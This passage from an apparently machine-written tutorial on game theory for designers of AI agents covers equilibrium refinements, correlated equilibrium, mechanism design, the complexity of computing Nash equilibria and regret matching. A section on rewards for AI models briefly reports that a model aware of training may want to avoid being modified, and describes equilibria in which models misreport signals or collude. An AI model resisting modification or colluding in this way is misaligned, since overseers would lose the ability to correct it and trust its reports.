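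Aharon and colleagues measure agreement by the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If ten agents split six to four between two options, that probability is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47. Independent coin tosses would give 0.5 on average, so a majority for one option doesn't by itself show that the agents are coordinating.

### Refinements

Some equilibria depend on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which gives each −1.

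In one equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares the market. In another, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent plans to respond to entry with a price war. The newcomer would lose by entering, and the incumbent never has to carry out its plan. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would do better to share. Selten's refinement, subgame perfection, rules out the second equilibrium by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that starts with a single decision and can be analysed on its own. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and sharing is its only equilibrium.

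The incumbent's threat also works if it plans a price war with any probability of at least 1/2, so this game has infinitely many equilibria. The game is an exception to Wilson's theorem because the incumbent gets the same payoff of 3 from every plan if the newcomer stays out. Van Damme warns that theorems about typical payoff tables may be of limited use for games with several moves, where such ties are common.

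Trembling-hand perfection can rule out equilibria in games without subgames. In the earlier example, two players get 1 each if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect, because any chance that the other player will choose B by mistake makes B strictly better.

Neither refinement helps choose between the two pure equilibria of the stag hunt. In both, each hunter's action is the only best response, and it remains so if mistakes are rare. Hunting stag, for example, remains the best response as long as the chance of a mistake is below 1/4.

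Forward induction means interpreting a player's past moves as part of a sensible plan, and it can sometimes do more to narrow the choice. Suppose the first hunter can either take a sure 3.5 or give it up to play the stag hunt, while the second hunter watches. Giving it up makes sense only if the first hunter intends to hunt stag, since hare would yield just 3. The second hunter should infer this and hunt stag too. But taking the 3.5 is still part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both would hunt hare if the hunt took place. Van Damme concludes that the different requirements for a good equilibrium can easily conflict.

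The practical lesson of refinements for a designer is to test situations that equilibrium play never reaches. For example, an incumbent agent trained against newcomers that always stay out may never have practised responding to entry, so the designer should start some tests just after an entry to see whether the agent's response makes sense. An agent whose program actually commits it to a price war is playing a different game, which a later section covers.

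### Correlated equilibrium

Agents can sometimes do better if they receive linked recommendations. Suppose two delivery robots reach a crossing from different streets, and each can go or wait. If both go, they block each other and lose time.

| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Go** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one robot goes and the other waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot goes half the time and averages 3, and they block each other a quarter of the time. A traffic light that shows green to one robot and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green, raises the average to 3.5. If the other robot obeys the light, a robot with green gets 6 by going and 5 by waiting, and a robot with red gets 1 by waiting and 0 by going. Each therefore does best to obey if the other does, so obeying the light is a correlated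 equilibrium.

Private recommendations can do better still. A mediator could choose with equal probability among three outcomes and tell each robot only its own part: only robot 1 goes, only robot 2 goes, or both wait. If a robot is told to go, the other will wait, so it should go. If it is told to wait, the other is equally likely to go or wait, so waiting gives it an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and going gives it (6 + 0)/2 = 3. Neither robot can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, and each averages 4. No lottery over the Nash equilibria could give both robots an average of 4, because their combined payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at most 7.

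The robot told to wait is indifferent between waiting and going, so a small change in its payoffs could make it go. If the mediator tells both robots to wait a quarter of the time instead of a third, a robot told to wait gets 2.6 on average by waiting and 2.4 by going, and the average payoff per robot falls only to 3.875. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so a linear program can find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

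The scheme requires a mediator that the agents trust and private channels. If a robot learns that both have been told to wait, it should go, so a robot that goes mostly at such moments suggests a leak. Correlation also doesn't remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The robots could still ignore the mediator and play one of the original three.

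### Changing the rules

Someone who controls the environment can often avoid choosing among equilibria. In the stag hunt, suppose a platform promises to pay c to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then worth 4p + c(1 − p), where p is the probability that the other player hunts stag. If c is above 2, hunting stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and if c is above 3, it is better whatever the other player does. The platform then never has to pay, as in Tennenholtz's example with the two service providers. The promise should stay below 5, since otherwise two players could gain by colluding so that one hunts hare and the other collects the payment.

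Letting one hunter move first while the other watches also works. The second hunter responds to stag with stag, so the first hunts stag in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the data-format game, this would favour whichever agent goes first, so the platform might want them to take turns going first.

Letting the agents talk is less reliable. Maskin discusses a game by Robert Aumann in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 7 if they play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a player who intends to play safe wants the other to cooperate, because that yields 8 instead of 7. Both will therefore promise to cooperate whatever they intend, so the promises carry no information. A deposit that players lose if they break their promise can help. Without a deposit, cooperating is the better choice only if the probability that the other player will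 cooperate is above 7/8. A deposit of 4 lowers this threshold to 3/8, and a deposit above 7 makes cooperating better whatever the other player does.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, apply this approach to designing AI agents. They treat the choice of agent as a game among the agents' owners, show that its equilibria can harm everyone, and propose mediators to realign the incentives.

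Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that produce a desired result in equilibrium. Maskin argues that the drawbacks of Nash equilibrium are much less serious there, for three reasons. The players should know what game they are in, because the designer has told them the rules. Researchers know the rules too, so they can test the same game in the laboratory. And the designer can choose a game with convenient properties, such as a single equilibrium or a best strategy for each player that doesn't depend on what the others do.

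The Vickrey auction has a best strategy of this kind when bidders know their own values and care only about the item and the money. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 should bid 10. Bidding more changes the result only when a rival has bid above 10, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding less can only make the bidder miss a chance to buy the item for less than 10.

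Maskin's argument is convincing for someone who runs a marketplace, but players may know the rules without knowing one another's payoffs, and even the Vickrey auction has bad equilibria. If one bidder values the item at 10 and bids 0, while the other values it at 8 and bids 20, neither can gain by changing only their own bid. The second bidder would lose money if the first bid between 8 and 20, so independent agents are unlikely to reach this equilibrium. But two colluding agents could use it to get the item for nothing.

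### Rewards as incentives for AI models

A developer who chooses rewards for an AI model is also writing the rules of a game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design as mechanism design for a single agent and points out that with several agents the result is an equilibrium rather than an optimum.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse rewards for models whose preferences and abilities are unknown. They assume that a model has its own payoff u, the designer adds a reward R, and the model chooses its reports and actions to maximise the expected value of u + R. A model can hide an ability but can't fake one. Giving rewards doesn't lower the designer's payoff, and the rewards can be as large as the designer likes.

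Bergemann and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, a designer can use rewards to make any feasible behaviour an equilibrium among two or more models if each model's private information affects its beliefs about the others. One part of the reward cancels the model's own payoff from the desired action. Another part scores the model's report against the other models' reports and is large enough to outweigh anything the model could gain by lying.

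In their example, two models each receive a high or low signal. Both signals are high in state 1, exactly one is low in state 0, and the two states are equally likely. A human wants both models to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but the models prefer action 1 in both states. The models report their signals, and the mechanism calls for action 1 only if both reports are high. Each model's score is a multiple of the following numbers.

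| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Report high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Report low** | 1 | −1 |

When a model's signal is high, the other's is also high with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff is 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. When its signal is low, the other's is certain to be high, so its expected payoff is 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it always produces the right actions.

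But there are other equilibria. In one, model 1 always reports high and model 2 always reports low, whatever their signals. If either switched alone, its score would fall, from 1/9 to −1 for model 1 and from 1 to 7/9 for model 2. Under these reports, the mechanism always calls for action 0, which is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the desired behaviour be one of the equilibria, and they leave stronger guarantees, including protection against collusion, to future work.

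Their assumption about how models respond to reward is also questionable. They suggest that a model's preferences could be whatever its training has reinforced, or a compact description of consistent choices. In either case, they treat u as fixed when the designer adds R. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that training can change an AI's utility function, and that a model aware of this may want to avoid being modified. A reward used in training may therefore alter the preferences it was meant to offset.

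Malenfant tested how models respond to payoffs stated in a prompt, rather than to rewards in training. He fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much an agent would gain by looking up the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when doing so would slightly lower its payoff, and always looked when it would slightly raise it. Fable 5 looked in 97.9 per cent of the cases where this lowered its payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. This could still fit the formula u + R if u includes concern for the partner, but a designer who knew only R would have predicted the wrong action. Before relying on stated rewards, the designer should vary them and check whether, and at what point, the model changes its choice.

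## Computing an equilibrium

Nash's proof shows that every finite game has an equilibrium, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds one quickly because each player can work out its strategy from its own payoffs. In a general-sum game, each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent among the actions it uses, so a solver has to find which actions each player uses.

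### Trying every support

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. In support enumeration, we guess the supports, solve for the probabilities, and check the result. Here is a small game with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

In every cell, at least one player gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. Neither player has tied payoffs against a pure strategy, so if one player didn't mix, the other would have a single best reply and wouldn't mix either. Both players therefore have to mix. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, the rows earn 4q, 2 + q and 3 − 3q. No value of q makes all three equal, so the row player mixes two rows.

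- Top and Bottom earn the same when q = 3/7, about 1.71 each. Middle then earns 2.43, so the row player would switch to it.
- Middle and Bottom earn the same when q = 1/4. But Left is better than Right against both of these rows, so the column player wouldn't mix.
- Top and Middle earn the same when q = 2/3, about 2.67 each, and Bottom earns only 1. The column player is indifferent if the row player chooses Top with probability 1/4 and Middle with probability 3/4. This is the game's only equilibrium.

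With two players, each guess leads to linear equations, which are easy to solve. With three or more, the equations multiply unknown probabilities together, which is why Nash's three-player poker game has an irrational solution.

There are too many guesses to check when players have many actions. Outside exceptional cases, the two supports in an equilibrium have the same size, but two players with n actions each still have (2n)!/(n!)² − 1 pairs of equal-sized supports. That is 184,755 pairs for 10 actions, about 138 billion for 20, and about 10²⁹ for 50. A computer that checks a million pairs per second would need about 38 hours for 20 actions and more than 10¹⁵ years for 50.

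### Following a path

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a more systematic method in 1964. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. Their method exempts one action from this condition. It then moves through combinations of strategies in which every other action meets the condition, and stops when the exempt action meets it too. In the game above, suppose Top is exempt.

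1. The row player starts with Top, and the column player responds with Right. Bottom is the best response to Right, so it satisfies the condition twice over, because it is both unused and a best response.
2. The row player can therefore start using Bottom. It shifts probability from Top to Bottom until Left becomes as good as Right for the column player, which happens when Bottom has probability 3/5.
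3. Left is now both unused and a best response, so the column player starts using it. When Left reaches probability 1/4, Middle becomes a best response.
4. The row player brings in Middle while keeping the column player indifferent. Bottom's probability falls to zero, leaving Top with 1/4 and Middle with 3/4.
5. Bottom is now unused, so it no longer has to be a best response. The column player raises the probability of Left to 2/3, where Top becomes a best response. Every action now satisfies the condition, so the players are at the equilibrium.

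Unless the game has ties, exactly one action satisfies the condition twice at each intermediate stop, so there is only one way to continue and one way to go back. The path can't return to an earlier stop, because that stop would then have three neighbours. The number of stops is finite, so the path has to end.

Strictly, the path begins one stage earlier, at an artificial point where neither player has chosen anything and every action counts as unused. A path can end only at this point or at an equilibrium. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and excluding the artificial point leaves an odd number of equilibria. This gives another proof that two-player games without such ties have an equilibrium.

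If a game has several equilibria, the method may return a different one depending on which action is exempt. Two designers using the same software with different settings could therefore program their agents for different equilibria. A designer can check for this by running the solver with each action exempt in turn, although some equilibria may not be reachable from the artificial point.

The method is often fast in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the path grows exponentially with the number of actions, no matter which action is exempt.

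### The end-of-a-line problem

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that captures this kind of search. It is based on a problem about a huge collection of points, one for every string of n bits. Given any point, one short program computes the next point and another computes the previous one, if they exist. The string of all zeros has a next point but no previous one. The task is to find another point with a neighbour on only one side.

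Such a point must exist, because the line that starts at the all-zeros string has to stop somewhere. But 100-bit strings give about 10³⁰ points, and the line may pass through most of them. PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can convert into this one in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because a program can compute the next and previous stops on a Lemke–Howson path from the current one.

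Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. A typical NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The corresponding question of whether a finite game has a Nash equilibrium is trivial, because every finite game has one.

Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that NP-hardness is the wrong tool for measuring how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Proving the task NP-hard would mean converting each 3-SAT problem into a game whose equilibria all revealed the answer. Whenever the 3-SAT problem had no solution, an equilibrium of the game would then be a short proof of that fact. Most researchers doubt that such short proofs always exist.

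The argument no longer applies if the designer needs an equilibrium with a particular property. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given payoff.

### Games that do arithmetic

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, first for games with four players and then for three. An efficient method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same for two-player games, which many researchers had expected to be easier. With Shang-Hua Teng, they extended the result to approximate equilibria whose permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

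The proofs use many-player games to do arithmetic. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and its probability of choosing 1 represents a number. A helper player, W, makes player Z's number equal the sum of X's and Y's. If W chooses 1, it earns a point for each of X and Y that chooses 1. If W chooses 0, it earns a point when Z chooses 1. Z earns a point for matching W.

In equilibrium, Z's number equals the sum, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. If Z's number were less than both the sum and 1, W would choose 1, and Z would match it by always choosing 1, making Z's number 1. If Z's number were more than the sum, W would choose 0 and Z's number would be 0. Both cases are contradictions. Similar groups of players can do other operations, and together they can encode the end-of-a-line problem. In the two-player version, each player acts for many small players, and a side game with high stakes makes each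 player give roughly equal weight to those it acts for.

Chen, Deng and Teng used an intermediate problem called a generalized circuit, in which such operations feed into one another in loops and each only has to be correct to within ε. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that this problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time when ε is 1/6 or more. The corresponding threshold for two-player games is unknown.

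PPAD-completeness does not prove that finding an equilibrium is slow. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The evidence for hardness is that nobody has found such an algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium may be easier to find. In one, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, but ε means little unless the range of payoffs is known. Researchers therefore shift and rescale each player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A designer has to convert ε back to the original payoffs to see how much a player could actually gain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, payoffs range from −10 to 10, and a player gains 9 by defecting against a cooperator. That is 9/20 = 0.45 of the range, so mutual cooperation counts as an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.45.

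Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium with a simple form. Suppose each player has N actions and (x, y) is an exact equilibrium.

1. Draw k actions at random from x and k from y. Each player now chooses uniformly from its own list, which may contain repeats.
2. The column player's list works like an opinion poll of y. For any row, the chance that its payoff against the list is more than ε/2 too high is at most e^(−kε²/2), and the same bound holds for too low. The row player's list approximates x equally well.
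3. The players have 2N actions between them, and each can err in two directions. If k is larger than 2 ln(4N)/ε², the chance of any such error is below 1, so some pair of lists has none.
4. With those lists, every row on the row player's list came from x and was a best response to y, so it now earns at most ε/2 less than the old best payoff. No other row earns more than ε/2 above that payoff. The row player can therefore gain at most ε by switching, and so can the column player.

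The proof starts from an unknown equilibrium, but it shows that a computer can find an approximate one by trying all pairs of lists of length k. This takes time N^(c log N/ε²) for some constant c. For a fixed ε, this running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With N = 1,000, for example, N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰¹.

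The search is still impractical. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.3, the formula gives lists of 185 actions, and each player has more than 10²⁰⁰ such lists.

### From one half to 0.30954

In 2006, Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou published a three-step algorithm for cases where ε = 1/2 is acceptable. Li and Li (2026) use it to introduce their own method in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*.

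1. Pick any strategy x for the row player, and find the column player's best response to it, y.
2. Find the row player's best response to y, called z.
3. Have the row player mix x and z equally, and have the column player play y.

The row player uses z, a best response to y, half the time and x the other half. Its payoff from x is at most 1 lower than from z, so it can gain at most 1/2 on average by switching. The column player uses y, which is a best response to x. Against z, it can gain at most 1 by switching, so its average gain is also at most 1/2.

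In the three-by-two game above, suppose x is Top. The column player's best response is Right, and the row player's best response to that is Bottom. The row player mixes Top and Bottom equally and earns 1.5. It could earn 3 by playing only Bottom, a gain of 1.5, or 0.375 of its payoff range of 4. The column player can't gain by switching. In the exact equilibrium, however, the column player chooses Left two thirds of the time, and the row player never uses Bottom. The strategies in an approximate equilibrium can therefore be very different from those in an exact one.

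Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou lowered the guaranteed error to about 0.382 in 2007, and Hartwig Bosse, Jaroslaw Byrka and Markakis lowered it to 0.364. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis then reached 0.3393. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains. When no small adjustment helps, it builds new strategies from the current pair. About fifteen years later, Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis improved this construction and lowered the error to 1/3. Most of these guarantees hold only up to an arbitrarily small extra error.

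There are games on which these last two algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow, so a better analysis of them couldn't have lowered the error further. In October 2026, Li and Li published a new algorithm with an error of about 0.30954. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. The work began with an email from Davit Gondauri, whose preprint had lowered the error from 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

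Their approach follows LegoNE, a framework that builds algorithms from standard operations, such as finding a best response. It replaces each operation with inequalities the operation guarantees, then has a computer find the largest gain the inequalities allow. The size of this calculation doesn't depend on the number of actions, so one calculation covers two-player games of every size.

A slightly better guarantee is available for symmetric games, where the players' positions are interchangeable. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm whose guarantee can be made arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29289. The algorithm returns one strategy for both players, which suits a designer who deploys identical copies of a program.

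It solves a series of zero-sum games, so it needs only linear programming. Let u(i, k) be the payoff from action i against action k. In the first zero-sum game, one side picks a pair of actions (i, j), the other picks an action k, and the first side wins u(i, k) − u(k, j). Let v be the value of this game.

If v is at most ε, the second side has a mixed strategy x such that no action played against x earns more than ε above what x earns against any action. In particular, no action earns more than ε above what x earns against itself, so both players using x is an approximate equilibrium with error at most ε. If v is larger than ε, the first side's optimal choice of i gives a strategy that earns at least 2v against itself. No action can earn more than 1, so a player can gain less than 1 − 2ε by switching. When ε = 1/3, the error is at most 1/3 in both cases. Jaillet and Farina then improve the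 strategy in the second case by mixing in solutions of further zero-sum games. At most 13 such steps reduce the error to 0.3.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some small constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes roughly N^(log N) time, so the search by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is close to the best possible. His proof assumes an exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD (PPAD-ETH), which holds that the end-of-a-line problem takes nearly exponential time. The result applies only to small ε, so it doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with an error well below 0.30954.

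With more players, existing algorithms give weaker guarantees. For k players, a simple one guarantees an error of 1 − 1/k, which approaches the useless value of 1 as k grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under PPAD-ETH, for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium with error at most ε takes more than polynomial time. For ε = 0.9, that number must be more than ten, since the simple algorithm achieves 0.9 with ten players.

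Their proof turns a two-player game into one with many players, each of whom submits a sequence of action pairs from the original game. A filter checks the sequences one position at a time and penalises pairs that score badly against the current mix. Players earn 1 if they are never penalised and 0 otherwise, and the filter is strict enough to keep the average payoff close to 0. If the mix never came close to an equilibrium of the original game, a player could submit the best pair for every position and earn almost 1. In an approximate equilibrium of the new game, players can't all gain that much by switching, so the mix at some position must yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

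In 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a related statement, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture of Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein. The conjecture is that finding a solution to a generalized circuit is still PPAD-hard when some small constant fraction of the operations may be completely wrong and the rest may be off by some constant error. The fraction can't be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fraction above 1/5, unless the permitted error is zero.

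*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) lists several hardness results that depended on the conjecture and were open to the objection that it might be false. OpenAI's proof addresses that objection. The results include some on market equilibria and some on stochastic games, in which the players' actions move the game between states. Some of the stochastic game results concern stationary coarse correlated equilibria, where players receive linked recommendations that depend only on the current state, and each player must decide whether to follow a recommendation before seeing it.

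*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the original conjecture also requires the conversion to be quasilinear, and OpenAI's proof addresses this version. In a quasilinear conversion, the length of the converted problem is at most the length of the original times a power of its logarithm. A lower bound on the time needed to solve the end-of-a-line problem therefore carries over almost unchanged to the converted problem.

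In September 2026, Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* gave a result about small errors that assumed both PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Given OpenAI's proof of the conjecture, the result now needs only PPAD-ETH. It shows that the exponent log N/ε² in the search by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is essentially the best possible as ε shrinks, as long as ε stays well above 1/√N. Halving the error therefore multiplies the exponent by about four. Earlier methods could only show that the exponent had to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

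### What survived the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's paper without human input. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)) for a constant c.

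PPAD-ETH is worded more cautiously than ETH. It requires an exponent of at least n divided by some power of log n, where n is now the combined length of the two programs in the end-of-a-line problem. A computer can write that problem as 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to n, so the new algorithms apply to it. But they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of √(log n), and as Deng and colleagues point out, PPAD-ETH already allows for such savings. An algorithm would contradict PPAD-ETH only if it reduced the exponent by more than any fixed power of log n, for example from n to n^0.99.

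The new algorithms don't make equilibria easier to find in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Still, PPAD-ETH is a strong assumption, since a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would refute it too. A designer should therefore be less confident in the quasi-polynomial lower bounds than in PPAD-completeness, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

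One well-known result did assume ordinary ETH. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein studied approximate equilibria whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would make it possible to solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. ETH ruled out solving 3-SAT that fast. The implication is still valid, and the 2026 algorithms are much slower than that, but the lower bound needs a new assumption.

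Brunner and colleagues propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990. The hypothesis allows small savings in the exponent but rules out reducing it from n to n^0.99 or any other power below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. Their argument also works for Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's reduction. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can find a good approximate equilibrium in time N^((log N)^0.99), even if 0.99 is replaced by any other power below 1, which still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

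### What hardness means for a designer

These theorems are about the worst games of each size, as the size grows. They don't show that a particular game with 50 actions per player is hard. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham found in 2004 that trying small supports first solved many standard test games faster than the Lemke–Howson method. A designer should run a solver before concluding that a game is too hard.

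The answer is easy to check by calculating the most that either player could gain by switching to a single action. This is the actual error for this game, and it may be far smaller than 0.30954. The designer should calculate it even when a solver reports success, and should convert it back to the original payoff scale. An error that stays high after several starts, or grows quickly as the designer adds actions to the model, is a warning sign.

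Hardness matters more when a system must handle games its designer has not seen. A protocol that requires every agent to compute an exact equilibrium of an arbitrary game before a deadline will probably fail on some games. The designer can restrict the rules so that the games have a structure that makes them easier to solve, or use correlated equilibrium, which takes only a linear program to compute when the payoff table is small enough to write down. Finding the best equilibrium is harder than finding an arbitrary one, so a platform operator who wants a good outcome may do better to change the payoffs.

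Some computer scientists think these results undermine equilibrium as a prediction. Kamal Jain argues that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. This reasoning is sound for general claims about behaviour. If some process of bargaining or trial and error reached equilibrium quickly in every game, a computer could simulate it and solve every problem in PPAD quickly. So if PPAD is hard, players can't always reach equilibrium in a reasonable time.

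But the objection doesn't show that the players in a particular market are out of equilibrium. The games in the hardness proofs encode circuits with feedback loops, and an ordinary pricing game may be nothing like them. Players may also come close enough to equilibrium that no one would gain much by changing strategy, and a platform can compute an equilibrium in advance and publish it. The objection is strongest when a designer assumes equilibrium play in a large, unfamiliar general-sum game and has no records of how the other agents behave. If the designer's solver can't find an equilibrium of that game, the designer has little reason to expect the other agents to play one.

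## Reaching equilibrium by learning

Players who can't calculate an equilibrium might still reach one by playing repeatedly and adjusting their strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, simple learning rules bring the players' average strategies close to an equilibrium, and programs that use such rules have beaten the best human poker players. In general-sum games the same rules guarantee much less, and several theorems show limits on what any learning rule can do.

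### Regret matching

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always using its best single action in hindsight. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published regret matching, a simple way to reduce regret. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual choices. The player then picks each action with probability proportional to that action's total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it picks uniformly at random.

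*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table adds a third round. Numbers are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Regrets from this round | Totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
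| **2** | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| **3** | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1, paper would have drawn instead of losing, which would have improved the player's score by 1, and scissors would have won, improving it by 2. After round 3 the player is back to mixing evenly, but it has lost all three rounds. Playing any single action in every round would have broken even, so the player's regret is 3, or 1 per round.

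The average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does. The proof tracks S, the sum of the squares of the positive regret totals.

1. Let Rₐ be the total for action a, counted as zero if negative, and let rₐ be how much more a earns in the next round than the player's expected payoff. S grows by at most 2ΣRₐrₐ + Σrₐ².
2. The player's probabilities are proportional to Rₐ, so ΣRₐrₐ is a multiple of the average amount by which the actions beat their own average. That amount is zero.
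3. With n actions and payoffs that span a range of Δ, Σrₐ² is at most nΔ². After T rounds S is at most nΔ²T, so no total exceeds Δ√(nT).
4. Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most Δ√(n/T).

In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and n is 3, so the bound falls to 0.01 after 120,000 rounds. The same bound holds on average if the player updates its totals with actual results instead of expected payoffs, provided the opponent can't foresee the player's random draws.

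Neller and Lanctot warn that an opponent who repeats the player's calculations can exploit a bias before the player corrects it. Such an opponent can win many rounds, but in a two-player zero-sum game, the player's average payoff can fall below the value of the game by at most the player's average regret. This is because the best single action in hindsight always earns at least that value on average.

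### From low regret to equilibrium

If the players of a two-player zero-sum game each have average regret at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues use this fact without proof in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, but the proof is short. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies, and let w be the row player's average payoff, so the column player's is −w.

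1. Over all the rounds, row i would have earned an average of u(i, ȳ). The row player's regret is at most ε, so u(i, ȳ) ≤ w + ε for every row.
2. For the same reason, u(x̄, j) ≥ w − ε for every column j.
3. The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) is an average of the payoffs in step 2, so it is at least w − ε. No row earns more than w + ε against ȳ, so the row player can gain at most 2ε by switching.
4. The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) is also an average of the payoffs in step 1, so it is at most w + ε. No column brings it below w − ε, so the column player can gain at most 2ε too.

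The argument needs both players to share the number w, which they do only in a zero-sum game. In the earlier data-format game, an agent gets 2 if both use its favourite format, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both use A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Each averages 1.5 and would have averaged only 1 by always using its favourite, so neither has any regret. But each agent's average strategy is to use each format half the time. If they did this independently, each would average 0.75 and could get 1 by switching to its favourite, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

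### Strategies that keep moving

The proof is about the players' average strategies, and their current strategies can keep changing. The table shows both players using regret matching in matching pennies, where the row player wants the coins to match. Each player starts with a regret total of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and updates these totals using expected payoffs.

| Probability of heads in round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
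|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player** | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Column player** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

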